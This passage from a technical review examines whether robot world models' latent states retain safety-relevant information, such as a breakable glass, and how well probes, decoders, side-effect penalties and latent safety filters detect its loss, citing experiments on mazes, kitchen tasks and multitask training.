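Pimentel and colleagues offer a way to measure the problem. They subtract the information available from a control, here the arm's position A as computed from the latent state:

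$$I(G;Z\mid A)=I(G;Z)-I(G;A)$$

If a probe that receives only the arm's position has a cross-entropy of 0.21 bits, the arm's position accounts for 0.076 of the 0.086 bits. That leaves only about 0.01 bits for anything else in the latent state. This remainder is an estimate, not a lower bound, because a better probe on the arm's position might shrink it. In part-of-speech tests on eleven languages, BERT's representations gave higher estimates than a control that depended only on the word itself in just five.

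*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses another control for a similar confound. Its probes predict whether a hidden state, copied from a given position in a language model's reasoning, will lead to the right answer. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison did better with the real labels, so they were using more than position. For the glass, a researcher could shuffle the labels among images in which the arm is in the same place. Collecting pairs of scenes that differ only in the glass would remove the link with the arm altogether.

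A high score from a powerful probe can also be misleading. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every English word a random grammatical category, the same each time the word appeared, and trained probes to predict it from a language model's representations. A nonlinear probe reached 97.3 percent accuracy on the real categories and 92.8 percent on the random ones, while a linear probe reached 97.2 and 71.2 percent. They conclude that the nonlinear probe's score reveals less about the representation, because so much of it could come from memorising words.

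Pimentel and colleagues disagree. They argue that if a probe can learn the task from the representation, the representation contains the information, so researchers should always use the best probe they can. The strongest probe does give the tightest bound on how much information about the glass remains, which helps when testing whether the glass is gone. But a probe about the size of a small reward predictor is more informative about whether such a predictor could use that information.

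### When the probe misses the glass

A weak probe can miss information that is present. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, Zhang's linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position, while the nonlinear probe scored 0.91. Scores also depend on which layer is probed. The linear score for the ball's position fell as low as −1.45 in DIAMOND's early layers but was 0.81 at the network's narrowest point. Zhang warns that a probe given one frame at a time may also miss information that the model spreads over several steps, such as whether a glass is sliding.

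Too few labels can have the same effect. Hewitt and Liang found that reducing the number of training sentences significantly lowered the accuracy of probes that identify which word another word depends on. For a rare event like a broken glass, the shortage may be worse than the total number of images suggests. Researchers can check this by refitting the probe on growing amounts of data. If the score is still rising, they need more labels. If it stays at chance while an image classifier learns quickly from the same labels, the encoder has probably lost the information about the glass or made it too hard to read to be useful.

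### Decoders that draw what isn't there

Some researchers freeze the model and train a decoder to turn latent states back into images. These images can omit information that the latent state contains or show details that it lacks, and the second error is more dangerous. A decoder trained on squared pixel error draws the average of all the images consistent with the latent state. If a glass always stands in the same place, is broken in 5 percent of the images, and the latent state contains no information about it, the best reconstruction is a blend of 95 percent intact glass and 5 percent broken glass. A person would see an intact glass in that blend.

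When the possibilities are more evenly balanced, their average is blurred. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) shows this with a triangular agent that the actions could move but not rotate. The frozen latent states kept its position but not its orientation, and the decoder drew a nearly symmetrical blob in the right place. When the actions could also rotate the agent, the decoder drew sharp triangles. A decoder that generates crisp images could hide the missing orientation by drawing a sharp triangle that points the wrong way.

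*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses the word hallucination for output that looks plausible but doesn't match reality. It notes that the encoder, the dynamics model and the decoder can each cause it, so a wrong picture doesn't identify which of the three is at fault.

Measuring the decoder's quality helps a little. *LePlanner* (2026) reports a similarity score of 0.9991 out of 1 for its TwoRooms decoder on held-out episodes, and uses that decoder's pictures as evidence about the model. Its Push-T decoder is 3.7 times better than drawing the average image. According to *LePlanner*, that is accurate enough to locate the block, but not to treat blur in the pictures as evidence about the model.

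A decoded image can score high on similarity even when a small object is missing. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) decoded LeWM's latent states with an average similarity of 0.991 for encoded states and 0.983 for predicted ones. They reasonably conclude that a complete loss of visual information is unlikely to explain their planner's failures. But the score averages over the whole image, so a glass that fills 1 percent of it could disappear and lower the score by only about 0.01. They also trained the decoder to reconstruct the true future image from predicted states, so it could have learned to correct some of the dynamics model's mistakes.

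*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) uses decoders only for illustration and probes for measurement. In one of its environments, a distractor fades from the decoded images at higher levels of the model. Its position is also harder to recover with probes at those levels, which makes the images more credible.

### Readable but unused

Singh's TwoRoom experiments show that a good probe score can mean little for behaviour. A linear probe recovered the agent's position from the frozen latent state with a score of 0.992 and an average error of 1.7 units, in a space where states could be more than 150 units apart. The planner, however, chose actions by the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the latent state of a goal image. That distance had a correlation of only 0.43 with true distance. It stopped rising about 80 units from the goal and fell slightly beyond 120, so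 a planner could reduce it by moving away from the goal.

Singh then changed only the planner's cost function, keeping the encoder and dynamics model frozen. With the original cost, the planner reached 26 percent of goals 100 steps away. Using the distance between positions recovered by the linear probe raised success to 88 percent, and using a learned estimate of the number of steps to the goal raised it to 98 percent. The position was therefore already in the latent state. The result comes from one simple environment, with 50 trials per condition and one training run for each set of weights.

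Information about a glass could go unused for the same reason. Squared distance weights differences in every entry of the latent state equally. Suppose breaking the glass changes one entry by 0.1, while moving shadows add 1 to the squared distance. The broken glass then adds only 0.01 to the planner's cost. A probe can still read the glass's state clearly by giving that entry a large weight.

Wang and colleagues found the same gap across four versions of LeWM that differed only in the extra losses used to train them. On Push-T, linear probes for the physical state, the last action and the action needed to reach the goal scored within 0.03 of each other across versions, while planning success ranged from 49.3 to 92.7 percent. The rank correlation between the latent cost of 64 random plans and their real outcomes also differed, from 0.28 for the least successful version to 0.41 for the most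 successful. Each version had a single training run of one epoch, so some of the difference may be chance. With ten epochs, the best version reached 98.7 percent, compared with a published 96 percent for LeWM, so the differences in success may mainly reflect how quickly each version learned to plan.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, show how to locate a planning failure. They took the released weights of two models that plan towards goal images, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, and ran every action sequence among the planner's final candidates. On a maze task with a small search, the candidates included a successful sequence in 90.3 percent of episodes, but the sequence JEPA-WM ranked first succeeded in only 56.2 percent.

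To separate bad predictions from a bad score, Zhang and Li also ranked the candidates by the encoding of the image each one actually led to. They measured regret, which is 0 for always picking the best candidate and 1 for picking at random. In the maze, using the real images cut JEPA-WM's regret from 0.61 to 0.06, so most of the error came from the dynamics model. On Push-T, regret fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so the planner would have chosen badly even with perfect predictions, because the distance used to score candidates was at fault.

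### Changing the latent state

Information may also go unused inside the dynamics model. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Linear probes could read many facts about the puzzles from the networks' internal states, but removing the directions that the probes relied on changed behaviour little more than removing random directions.

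Experiments of this kind are called causal interventions, and Zhang carried out one on IRIS. At the fifth layer, Zhang pushed each hidden state h along the direction ŵ that the linear probe had found for a fact such as the ball's position:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\hat w$$

IRIS's next-token predictions changed more as the push α grew, with correlations of about 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle. At α = 40, the change was about 16 times larger for the paddle than for the ball. Zhang interprets this as confirmation that the model uses these representations.

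The evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. Pushing a hidden state further in almost any direction will probably change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measure also captures only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. The paper probed both IRIS and DIAMOND but reports intervention results only for IRIS on Breakout. IRIS also learns its tokens by reconstructing images, so the result wouldn't show what a decoder-free model uses.

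Liu and Chen (2026) used a stricter test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. They trained a recurrent model on two colliding objects, edited its 192-number hidden state once to change an object's velocity, and let the model run on its own for 12 steps. They then compared the rollout with the simulator's output after the same change. Their controls included no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. An edit confined to four directions passed these tests for velocity, but edits to position failed the controls for specificity. Part of the success may come from the training data, which included recordings with altered velocities.

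For a decoder-free model, the closest test is on TD-MPC2. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, trained 35 models to swing up a pendulum, using seven combinations of settings. They edited the encoded latent state, rolled the model forward, and compared its response with the simulator's:

$$\text{error}=\frac{\lVert\text{model's response}-\text{simulator's response}\rVert}{\lVert\text{simulator's response}\rVert}$$

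The paper adds a small constant to the denominator. A model that doesn't respond at all scores 1, and one that predicts a response of the right size in the opposite direction scores 2. With the default settings, the error was 1.00 after 5 steps, 1.61 after 10 and 2.09 after 25. The error was above 1 at 10 and 25 steps for all seven settings.

In six of the seven settings, these models' 10-step predictions without any edit were significantly better than those of a method that looked up the most similar recorded state, so the models had not simply memorised their training data. They could follow ordinary trajectories and still respond wrongly to a change.

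Francisco and colleagues caution that their results depend on how they translated latent states back into observations and on which directions they edited. They also ran the test on states outside the training data, where one would expect any model to do worse. Because the pendulum's motion determines the reward, the experiment can't show how TD-MPC2 treats an object that doesn't affect the reward.

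To test this on the glass, a researcher could encode a scene with the glass intact, shift its latent state towards that of the same scene with the glass broken, and roll the model forward. If the dynamics model uses information about the glass, the glass should stay broken in later predicted states while the arm and block move as before. A random shift of the same length should not have this effect.

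## Do consequences that matter to people disappear in practice?

A robot's predicted latent states may have uses besides planning. A person may look at images decoded from them before approving a plan, a safety filter may check them for danger, and a designer may add a cost term that lowers a plan's score for predicted harm. All of these depend on what the states contain. If the states contain no information about the glass, the decoder draws whatever it learned to draw in that spot, and the cost term gives the same penalty to a plan that breaks the glass as to one that doesn't.

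### Harm that the reward leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of a negative side effect, the field's term for harm that the reward does not penalize. A robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If knocking over the vase is the most effective way to move the box, the robot will probably do so. The designer could add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such accident in advance.

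Amodei and colleagues considered penalising any change to the environment, for example by measuring the distance between the present state and the state that would have followed if the robot had stayed passive. They warned that such a penalty may depend heavily on how the system represents the state. One representation might treat a spinning fan as constant, and another as always changing. If the latent state is the same whether the glass is intact or broken, the distance is zero and the robot is not penalised for breaking the glass.

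Later penalties compare what the robot can still achieve. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares which states the robot can reach now with which it could have reached from a baseline state. It criticises a cruder measure that charges the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used values instead of reachable states:

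$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

R is the task reward, and each Q_i is the total the agent could still collect after an action under one of n auxiliary rewards. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step on which the glass is standing, with γ = 0.9. Doing nothing gives a discounted total of 10. Sweeping the glass off the table leaves only the current step's reward of 1, so the penalty is 9λ. Now suppose Q_i is computed from a latent state that omits the glass, and the arm returns to its starting place after the sweep. Both actions then lead to the same latent state, so their values are equal and the penalty is zero.

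Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a grid game in which an agent earns reward for tasks such as building grey patterns, while fragile green patterns earn nothing. They scored side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. On the hardest task, the penalised agent caused 39 percent as much damage as an unpenalised one and earned 111 percent as much reward. On another task, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the damage. The auxiliary reward was the output of an encoder that compressed the observation to a single number, but the agent estimated its values from the game's grid, where the green cells were always visible. The results therefore don't show that the penalty would work on a latent state that omits the green cells.

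### How a latent safety filter works

A safety filter takes a different approach. It leaves the planner's score alone, checks each proposed action, and replaces the dangerous ones. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, describe the usual construction. A classifier ℓ reads a latent state and outputs a negative number if it represents a failure. The world model's dynamics f then serve as a simulator in which to learn a safety value, which, apart from discounting, is

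$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}$$

The minimum makes the value negative if no action can avoid a future failure. Suppose ℓ is 1 while the glass stands and −1 once it breaks. If the arm is swinging too fast for any command to stop it in time, V is already −1 before the glass breaks. The filter allows the planner's action only if the next latent state has a positive value, and otherwise switches to a fallback policy.

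Agrawal and colleagues also let a user define the failure at run time by supplying an image of it. The filter compares the encoding of that image with the current latent state and keeps the robot away from states that are too similar. In one test, a robot arm swept objects across a table while avoiding a user-chosen region. If the encoder dropped a glass, an image of the broken glass would have the same encoding as the scene with the glass intact. The filter would then treat the intact scene as a failure, and raising the similarity threshold to prevent this would also make it accept the broken glass. Agrawal and colleagues found that the world model's raw latent states often gave a poor measure of similarity, so they trained an extra network to transform them. That network reads only the latent state, so it can't restore a missing object.

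Other designs have the same dependence. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) trains a world model in the style of LeWorldModel and a small classifier that checks whether predicted latent states enter an obstacle. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that an optimistic world model can predict harmless outcomes for unsafe actions and delay the filter's intervention. Its remedy makes the filter more cautious when predicted latent states differ from those the encoder later infers. If both omit the glass, they can match even when the glass breaks, and this remedy would not make the filter more cautious.

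Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove that a latent state can lose safety-relevant information with no warning. In their example, the latent state records one quantity, x₁, and omits another, x₂, which grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly zero. Safety is 1 − x₁ − x₂, up to a constant. Suppose x₁ stays at zero. If x₂ starts at 0.01 and grows by a factor of e every second, safety turns negative after about 4.6 seconds. If x₂ starts at zero, the system stays safe for ever. Both runs produce identical latent states and actions, and the latent model predicts both without error, so no monitor that uses only latent states and actions can tell them apart.

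The proof assumes a hidden quantity that is absent from the latent state, grows, and can lower safety without limit. If the hidden quantity decays instead, a filter can still guarantee safety by keeping an extra margin that covers the fiber defect, the paper's term for the largest drop in safety among states that share a latent state. The glass is an intermediate case. Breaking it lowers safety by a limited amount, but if safety is 1 for intact and −1 for broken, the fiber defect is the whole range, and a filter with a margin that large would have to refuse every action.

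### A block in a maze

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues measured how many safe actions a latent state forces a filter to refuse. A simulated ball rolls through a U-shaped maze with seven free cells, and in each episode the simulator places a stationary block in one of them at random. The encoder receives the ball's position and velocity and two successive camera images. Only the images show the block. Each action is a run of five pushes, and it counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

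They compared three latent states. The first was the planner's, a vector of 192 numbers from the world model that Toso, LeCun and colleagues built with next-latent prediction and inverse dynamics. The second came from a version of that model with an added safety-label predictor, whose loss also trained the encoder. The third came from a separate encoder trained only on safety labels and braking times, which left the world model unchanged. The planner used the original world model in every case.

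Their measure uses logged actions that the simulator has labelled safe or hazardous. They divide the latent states into 100 groups of similar states and the actions into nine groups, and call each pairing of a state group with an action group a cell. The overlap is the share of safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one hazardous action. Suppose one cell holds 50 safe actions, another holds 30 safe and 5 hazardous actions, and a third holds 15 hazardous actions. The overlap is 30 out of 80, or 37.5 percent.

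A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no logged hazard must refuse the whole middle cell, including its 30 safe actions. It loses no other safe actions, because it can accept the 50 and refuse the 15. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter must refuse. A classifier that reads the latent state directly can refuse fewer, because it can separate actions within a cell. The overlap also depends on the number of cells. With 200 groups of latent states instead of 100, the planner's overlap fell from about 96 percent to about 85, and the safety encoder's from about 45 to 37.

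For the filters they ran, the researchers trained the same small classifier on each latent state to give every action a risk score. They then chose a threshold by conformal calibration on 598 held-out hazards. For a target of 2 percent, the threshold is the 11th lowest score among these hazards, and the filter refuses any action that scores at least as high. If new hazards come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the chance of accepting one is at most 11 in 599, or about 1.8 percent. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is useless, but the filter then refuses more safe actions.

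| | Planner's latent state | Jointly trained latent state | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted (target 2%) | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block, accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

The filter on the planner's latent state met its overall target, so an overseer who checked only the overall rate would have approved it, but it accepted more than one in seven of the hazards that the block caused. The guarantee is an average over all hazards, and most hazards in the maze come from walls, which stand in the same place in every episode. If the filter caught every wall hazard, its overall acceptance rate of 1.8 percent would mean that the block caused about 12 percent of hazards.

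### Six hundred pairs of scenes

The scene pairs test the missing object directly. The two scenes in each pair have the same ball, velocity, goal and action. Only the block's position differs, which makes the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The researchers found 1,794 such pairs and drew 600 at random. A filter separates a pair if it refuses the hazardous action and accepts the safe one, so it can't succeed by using information about the ball instead of the block.

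The filter on the planner's latent state separated none of the 600 pairs. It refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, although one scene in each of those 116 would have ended in a collision. The two latent states in a pair were almost identical, with a median distance about 0.000012 times that between unrelated hazard scenes. The ratio was 0.011 for the jointly trained latent state and 0.88 for the safety encoder. A probe could in principle amplify the difference, but the classifier's scores differed by at most 0.00016 within any pair.

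LeWorldModel's losses would have somewhat favoured keeping information about the block, which varies between episodes but not within them. The world model in the maze relied instead on inverse dynamics, which favours information about what the actions move. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) reports that an encoder trained this way collapsed in the extreme case where the actions controlled nothing. The block does affect the ball's motion, because the ball stops when it hits the block, but such collisions were probably too rare in the random training data to affect the loss much. The block's effect on the ball still made it more likely to be encoded than the glass, which never affects the arm.

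It is unclear why the safety labels helped so little in joint training. Their loss had a weight of one, and the researchers report no other weight. The safety encoder was a convolutional network with 20 outputs that learned to predict braking time as well as safety, while the world model used a transformer. The comparison shows that a small network could learn from labels to represent the block in the images, but it doesn't isolate why one encoder kept the block and the other didn't. The planner's and the jointly trained latent states also come from one training run each.

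Finally, the researchers ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes. The block left a path to the goal in 109 of them, and the first two columns of results cover only those 109. An episode counts as stopped if it ended without a collision and without reaching the goal.

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| On the planner's latent state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
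| On the jointly trained latent state | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| On the safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| On the simulator's true state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

Collisions with the block fell from 11 to 3 percent even with a filter that had almost no information about the block, because that filter stopped the ball so often. The accident rate can therefore be low even when information about an object is missing, if the robot does little. There would be strong pressure to relax such a filter, which would let through more collisions with the block. The safety encoder removed most collisions without reducing the number of goals reached, though it let through more wall collisions than the other two latent filters.

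### When the camera can't show the danger

The block was in the image, so an additional encoder could find it. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy used a real robot arm and two kitchen tasks to study the case where the sensor itself gives too little information.

In one task the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. An infrared camera shows the wax's temperature, but an ordinary camera shows only the melting. The researchers trained one Dreamer world model on ordinary images and another on both kinds, then built a safety filter on each. Over 20 trials, the filter with infrared images always lifted the pan, while the filter with only ordinary images failed to lift it 85 percent of the time.

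To measure how much each sensor revealed about whether the wax had overheated, they trained linear probes on the encoded images and computed the mutual-information bound as a share of the total uncertainty about overheating. The ordinary camera scored 0.221 and the infrared camera 0.801. The difference in accuracy was much smaller, at 87 against 97 percent, because overheating was the rarer outcome. The probes used the world model's encodings, so the ordinary camera's low score could partly reflect an encoder that dropped visible clues such as melting.

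The missing temperature also made the model worse at predicting the effects of actions. In 16-step rollouts, the camera-only model often predicted overheating when the wax stayed safe. In one recorded example, it did so while the arm was lifting the pan off the heat. If lifting appears as dangerous as waiting, training in that model does little to teach a fallback policy to lift the pan.

To remedy this, Kim and colleagues gave the model only ordinary images as input but trained it to reconstruct the infrared images too. The robot therefore needs no infrared camera after training.

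| | Camera only | Camera and infrared | Camera input, both reconstructed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan lifted, 20 trials | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of uncertainty about overheating removed | 0.221 | 0.853 | 0.15 |
| Prediction over 16 steps (F1 score, 1 is perfect) | 0.899 | 0.986 | 0.943 |
| Infrared brightness when the filter stepped in (limit 0.75) | 0.587 ± 0.303 | 0.695 ± 0.073 | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

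The retrained model lifted the pan every time, although its encodings revealed no more about the temperature than before. It had apparently learned that lifting a pan makes overheating less likely, which doesn't require knowing how hot the wax is now. Because it couldn't tell when to act, it lifted the pan early and at widely varying temperatures. Someone who saw only that it lifted the pan 100 percent of the time would probably conclude that it had learned to estimate temperature.

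In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera showed spilled rice clearly, scoring 0.962 on the information measure, but it couldn't show whether the bottle was full before any rice came out. With 50 full bottles, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20 percent for more than half of the movements that then caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once.

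Here the researchers kept the models and recalibrated the filters, aiming to let through at most 12 percent of spills. The camera-only filter then stepped in at a predicted risk of 2 percent, and the filter with touch at 24 percent. Both allowed 14 percent of pours from full bottles. With empty bottles, which are harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60 percent of pours and the camera-only filter 18 percent. As in the maze, calibration made the filter safer by making it block actions whose risk it couldn't determine.

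### Latent states trained on reward

Neither experiment used a latent state trained to predict reward and value, and no published study appears to have run the scene-pair test on TD-MPC2, MuZero or Deep Bisimulation for Control. Even repeating the maze experiment with one of these methods would be a poor test of whether the latent state loses the glass. The block cut the ball off from the goal in 41 of the 150 planning episodes, so an encoder trained on a reward for reaching the goal could predict that reward better by representing the block. The test needs an object that the ball could damage without losing any reward.

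The closest results cover only parts of the question. Pendharkar used tiny synthetic images, and no probe has confirmed the information loss suggested by the clusters of walls, cars and trucks in Deep Bisimulation for Control. Guei and colleagues used a decoder to help train MuZero's latent states, and Francisco and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on a pendulum with no other object in the scene.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) comes closest to a safety test on a reward-trained model. Its system, SPOWL, starts from TD-MPC2 and adds networks that predict both a cost, which rises when the robot breaks a safety rule, and the total future cost. Its planner looks for action sequences that beat a cautious policy on both reward and cost. The researchers compared SPOWL with plain TD-MPC2 on simulated robots after 5 million steps.

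| Task | TD-MPC2, reward | TD-MPC2, cost | SPOWL, reward | SPOWL, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 | 52.3 | 26.9 | 1.5 |
| PointPush1 | 20.8 | 34.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 27.4 | 179.0 | 13.7 | 4.8 |

On the first two tasks, SPOWL avoided almost all the harm at a small loss of reward, so TD-MPC2 was breaking safety rules for very little gain. This is a measured example of the vase problem, but it doesn't show that TD-MPC2's latent states lacked information about the hazards. The robots received numerical readings, including distances from a laser scanner, so that information may well have survived in the latent states even though the planner's score didn't penalize harm. SPOWL's cost predictors changed both the latent state and the score, so the improvement can't be attributed to either change alone. Training a cost predictor on frozen TD-MPC2 states would separate the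 two effects.

Latyshev and colleagues also added a decoder to SPOWL. The decoder did not improve safety and significantly lowered reward. It may have had nothing useful to add, because cost labels already trained the latent state and the numerical inputs included the hazards. The result is therefore weak evidence about models trained on camera images.

Training on reward can also lose information that the task itself needs. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) describes a robot that learns its reward from demonstrations while it trains. Its encoder normally doesn't learn from the reward and value losses. When the researchers trained the encoder on those losses too, as in TD-MPC2, the latent state collapsed in four of five runs. During the collapse, the learned reward couldn't distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own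 attempts, and the number of successes fell by more than half. Learning with a reward that changes during training is harder than learning with the fixed reward in the table scene, but a robot that learns its reward from people's demonstrations would have to do it.

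## Does training on more rewards or more predictions widen what is kept?

A designer who knows that the reward ignores the glass can change what trains the latent state. The designer can train on many tasks, so that some rewards depend on glasses, or add an auxiliary head, an extra predictor whose loss also shapes the latent state, to predict whether the glass is standing. The designer can also make the model predict a richer description of the scene than a reward.

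### Many tasks, one encoder

According to the transfer theorem for bisimulation, a representation keeps the causal ancestors of its reward. A representation that serves several rewards must keep the ancestors of all of them. If a robot learns to push the block, put the glass on a shelf and plug in a lamp, then the block, the glass and the plug each affect some reward. The variety of tasks matters more than their number. Walking and running depend on the same body, so training on both keeps little more than training on one.

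The multitask version of TD-MPC2 applies this idea on a large scale. Hansen and colleagues trained each model on the same 80 tasks, 50 from Meta-World, where a robot arm handles objects such as doors, and 30 from the DeepMind Control Suite. They used 545 million transitions collected while training 240 single-task agents. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score rose from 16.0 for a model with 1 million parameters to 68.0 with 48 million and 70.6 with 317 million. The largest model took about 33 days to train on one graphics card, compared with 12 for the 48-million-parameter model.

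These scores measure task performance, and the latent state may not have widened as much as the theory suggests, because the encoder receives a task embedding (a learned list of numbers that identifies the current task) along with the observation. It can therefore represent the glass when the task is shelving and drop it when the task is pushing the block, without losing reward on either task.

Giving the embedding only to the reward, value and policy networks would partly solve this problem. But if glasses appear only in the shelving recordings, the encoder can infer the task from the image, and no reward requires it to represent a glass beside a block. The designer would need to train on both rewards for the same scenes, for example by computing the shelving reward for every recorded block push.

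Hansen and colleagues found that task embeddings were more similar between tasks that shared a body or objects than between tasks that shared an objective. This is mildly encouraging, since the encoder may treat two tasks on the same table alike.

*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2026) trains this model's successor, Newt, on 200 tasks with language instructions. Newt learns first from demonstrations, then from its own interaction with all the tasks. It adapts quickly to new tasks, but Hansen, Su and Wang write in the notes released with the models that they do not expect it to perform reliably on unseen tasks without further training.

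*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares Newt with MR.Q, an agent that learns to predict its next latent state, the reward and the end of the episode but never plans. After training on 200 tasks, MR.Q scored 0.13 on 28 held-out tasks and Newt scored 0.09. After 200,000 further steps on each held-out task, MR.Q scored 0.62 and Newt scored 0.55. Training on the 200 tasks had therefore not prepared either agent to do the new ones well without further training.

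In the same study, Obando-Ceron and colleagues counted how many directions account for 95 percent of the variation in the features. The count was 89 on one group of tasks and 66 on another with MR.Q's encoder, and 21 and 15 without it. The agent without an encoder used the raw numerical inputs and the instruction as its features. An encoder's output can't contain more information than its input, so the higher counts show that MR.Q spreads information over more directions, not that it keeps more information.

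Adding tasks also has a drawback, because they compete for the same network. *Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) reports that standard single models reconstruct and predict poorly when dynamics are diverse. Its method uses modules that adapt to the task, which may improve performance but also lets a module specialise in what its own tasks need.

A later model from Newt's lead developer doesn't rely on rewards to widen the latent state. Hansen and Wang's *MMBench2 World Model Checkpoints* describes a model of 210 tasks that compresses video with an encoder and a decoder of 50 million parameters each. A separate dynamics model then learns on the frozen encodings. The training data, described in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), include recordings of people playing freely. These probably contain more accidents than recordings of experts.

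### Agents that can reach many goals

A theorem seems to promise more than these experiments show. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal, such as a series of states to reach in order, and chooses actions. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal with up to n sub-goals in sequence, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that its choices alone determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

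$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose someone replaces the glass after every sweep. The agent can succeed by sweeping ten times and breaking at most r glasses, or by sweeping ten times and breaking more than r, and its first action commits it to one option. If a competent agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r" at around r = 7 as r increases, its policy encodes a breakage rate of about 70 percent.

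With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of one half is at most 0.075. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability. An agent could therefore treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible and still be within the theorem's bound. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents may not need to learn rare transitions.

The result does not apply to short-sighted agents, which only have to achieve goals in their next step. Even an optimal policy for such an agent contains no information about the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing a short-sighted agent whose policy is optimal whatever those probabilities are.

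The bound also does not constrain narrow agents, but for a different reason. It applies to a transition only if the agent is competent at goals that involve that transition. A robot that has only pursued goals about the block may fail completely when its goal concerns the glass. Then δ is 1, the denominator is zero and the bound places no constraint. A robot trained on the single reward from the table scene is a narrow agent in this sense.

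Even for a broadly competent robot, the theorem gives less assurance than its title suggests that information about the glass will be kept. It assumes that every state can be reached from every other, but a robot that breaks the glass can't return to the earlier state unless it can fetch a new one. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption and covers less general agents.

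The larger gap is that the theorem shows only that the goal-conditioned policy as a whole contains a world model. Like multitask TD-MPC2, an agent could use knowledge about breaking glasses when its goal concerns a glass, and compute latent states without the glass when its goal concerns the block. The theorem therefore supports training on many goals to teach a model how glasses behave, but it doesn't show that the model will represent the glass when the goal concerns the block.

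Richens and colleagues also ran their procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The environment had no objects or images, so the experiment tests the mathematics more than how a robot would handle objects on a table.

### How heavily must a head count?

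An auxiliary head names the consequence directly. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{model}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{head}}$$

where λ is the weight of the head's loss. If λ is too small, the head may leave the encoder unchanged.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the glass is standing in half of the images (y = 1) and broken in the other half (y = −1), and the encoder adds g·y to one entry of the latent state. Other features cause random variation in that entry, with a variance of 0.25. The best linear head then has an average squared error of 0.25/(g² + 0.25). Suppose also that the dynamics model can't foresee whether the glass will be broken. If training can adjust the prediction target, as in LeWorldModel, encoding the glass adds g² to the prediction loss. The part of the loss that depends on the glass is

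$$g^2+\lambda\,\frac{0.25}{g^2+0.25}$$

This is smallest at g² = 0.5√λ − 0.25, or at zero when that number is negative.

| Weight λ | Best g² | Head's error (1 means no better than guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 3.75 | 0.06 |

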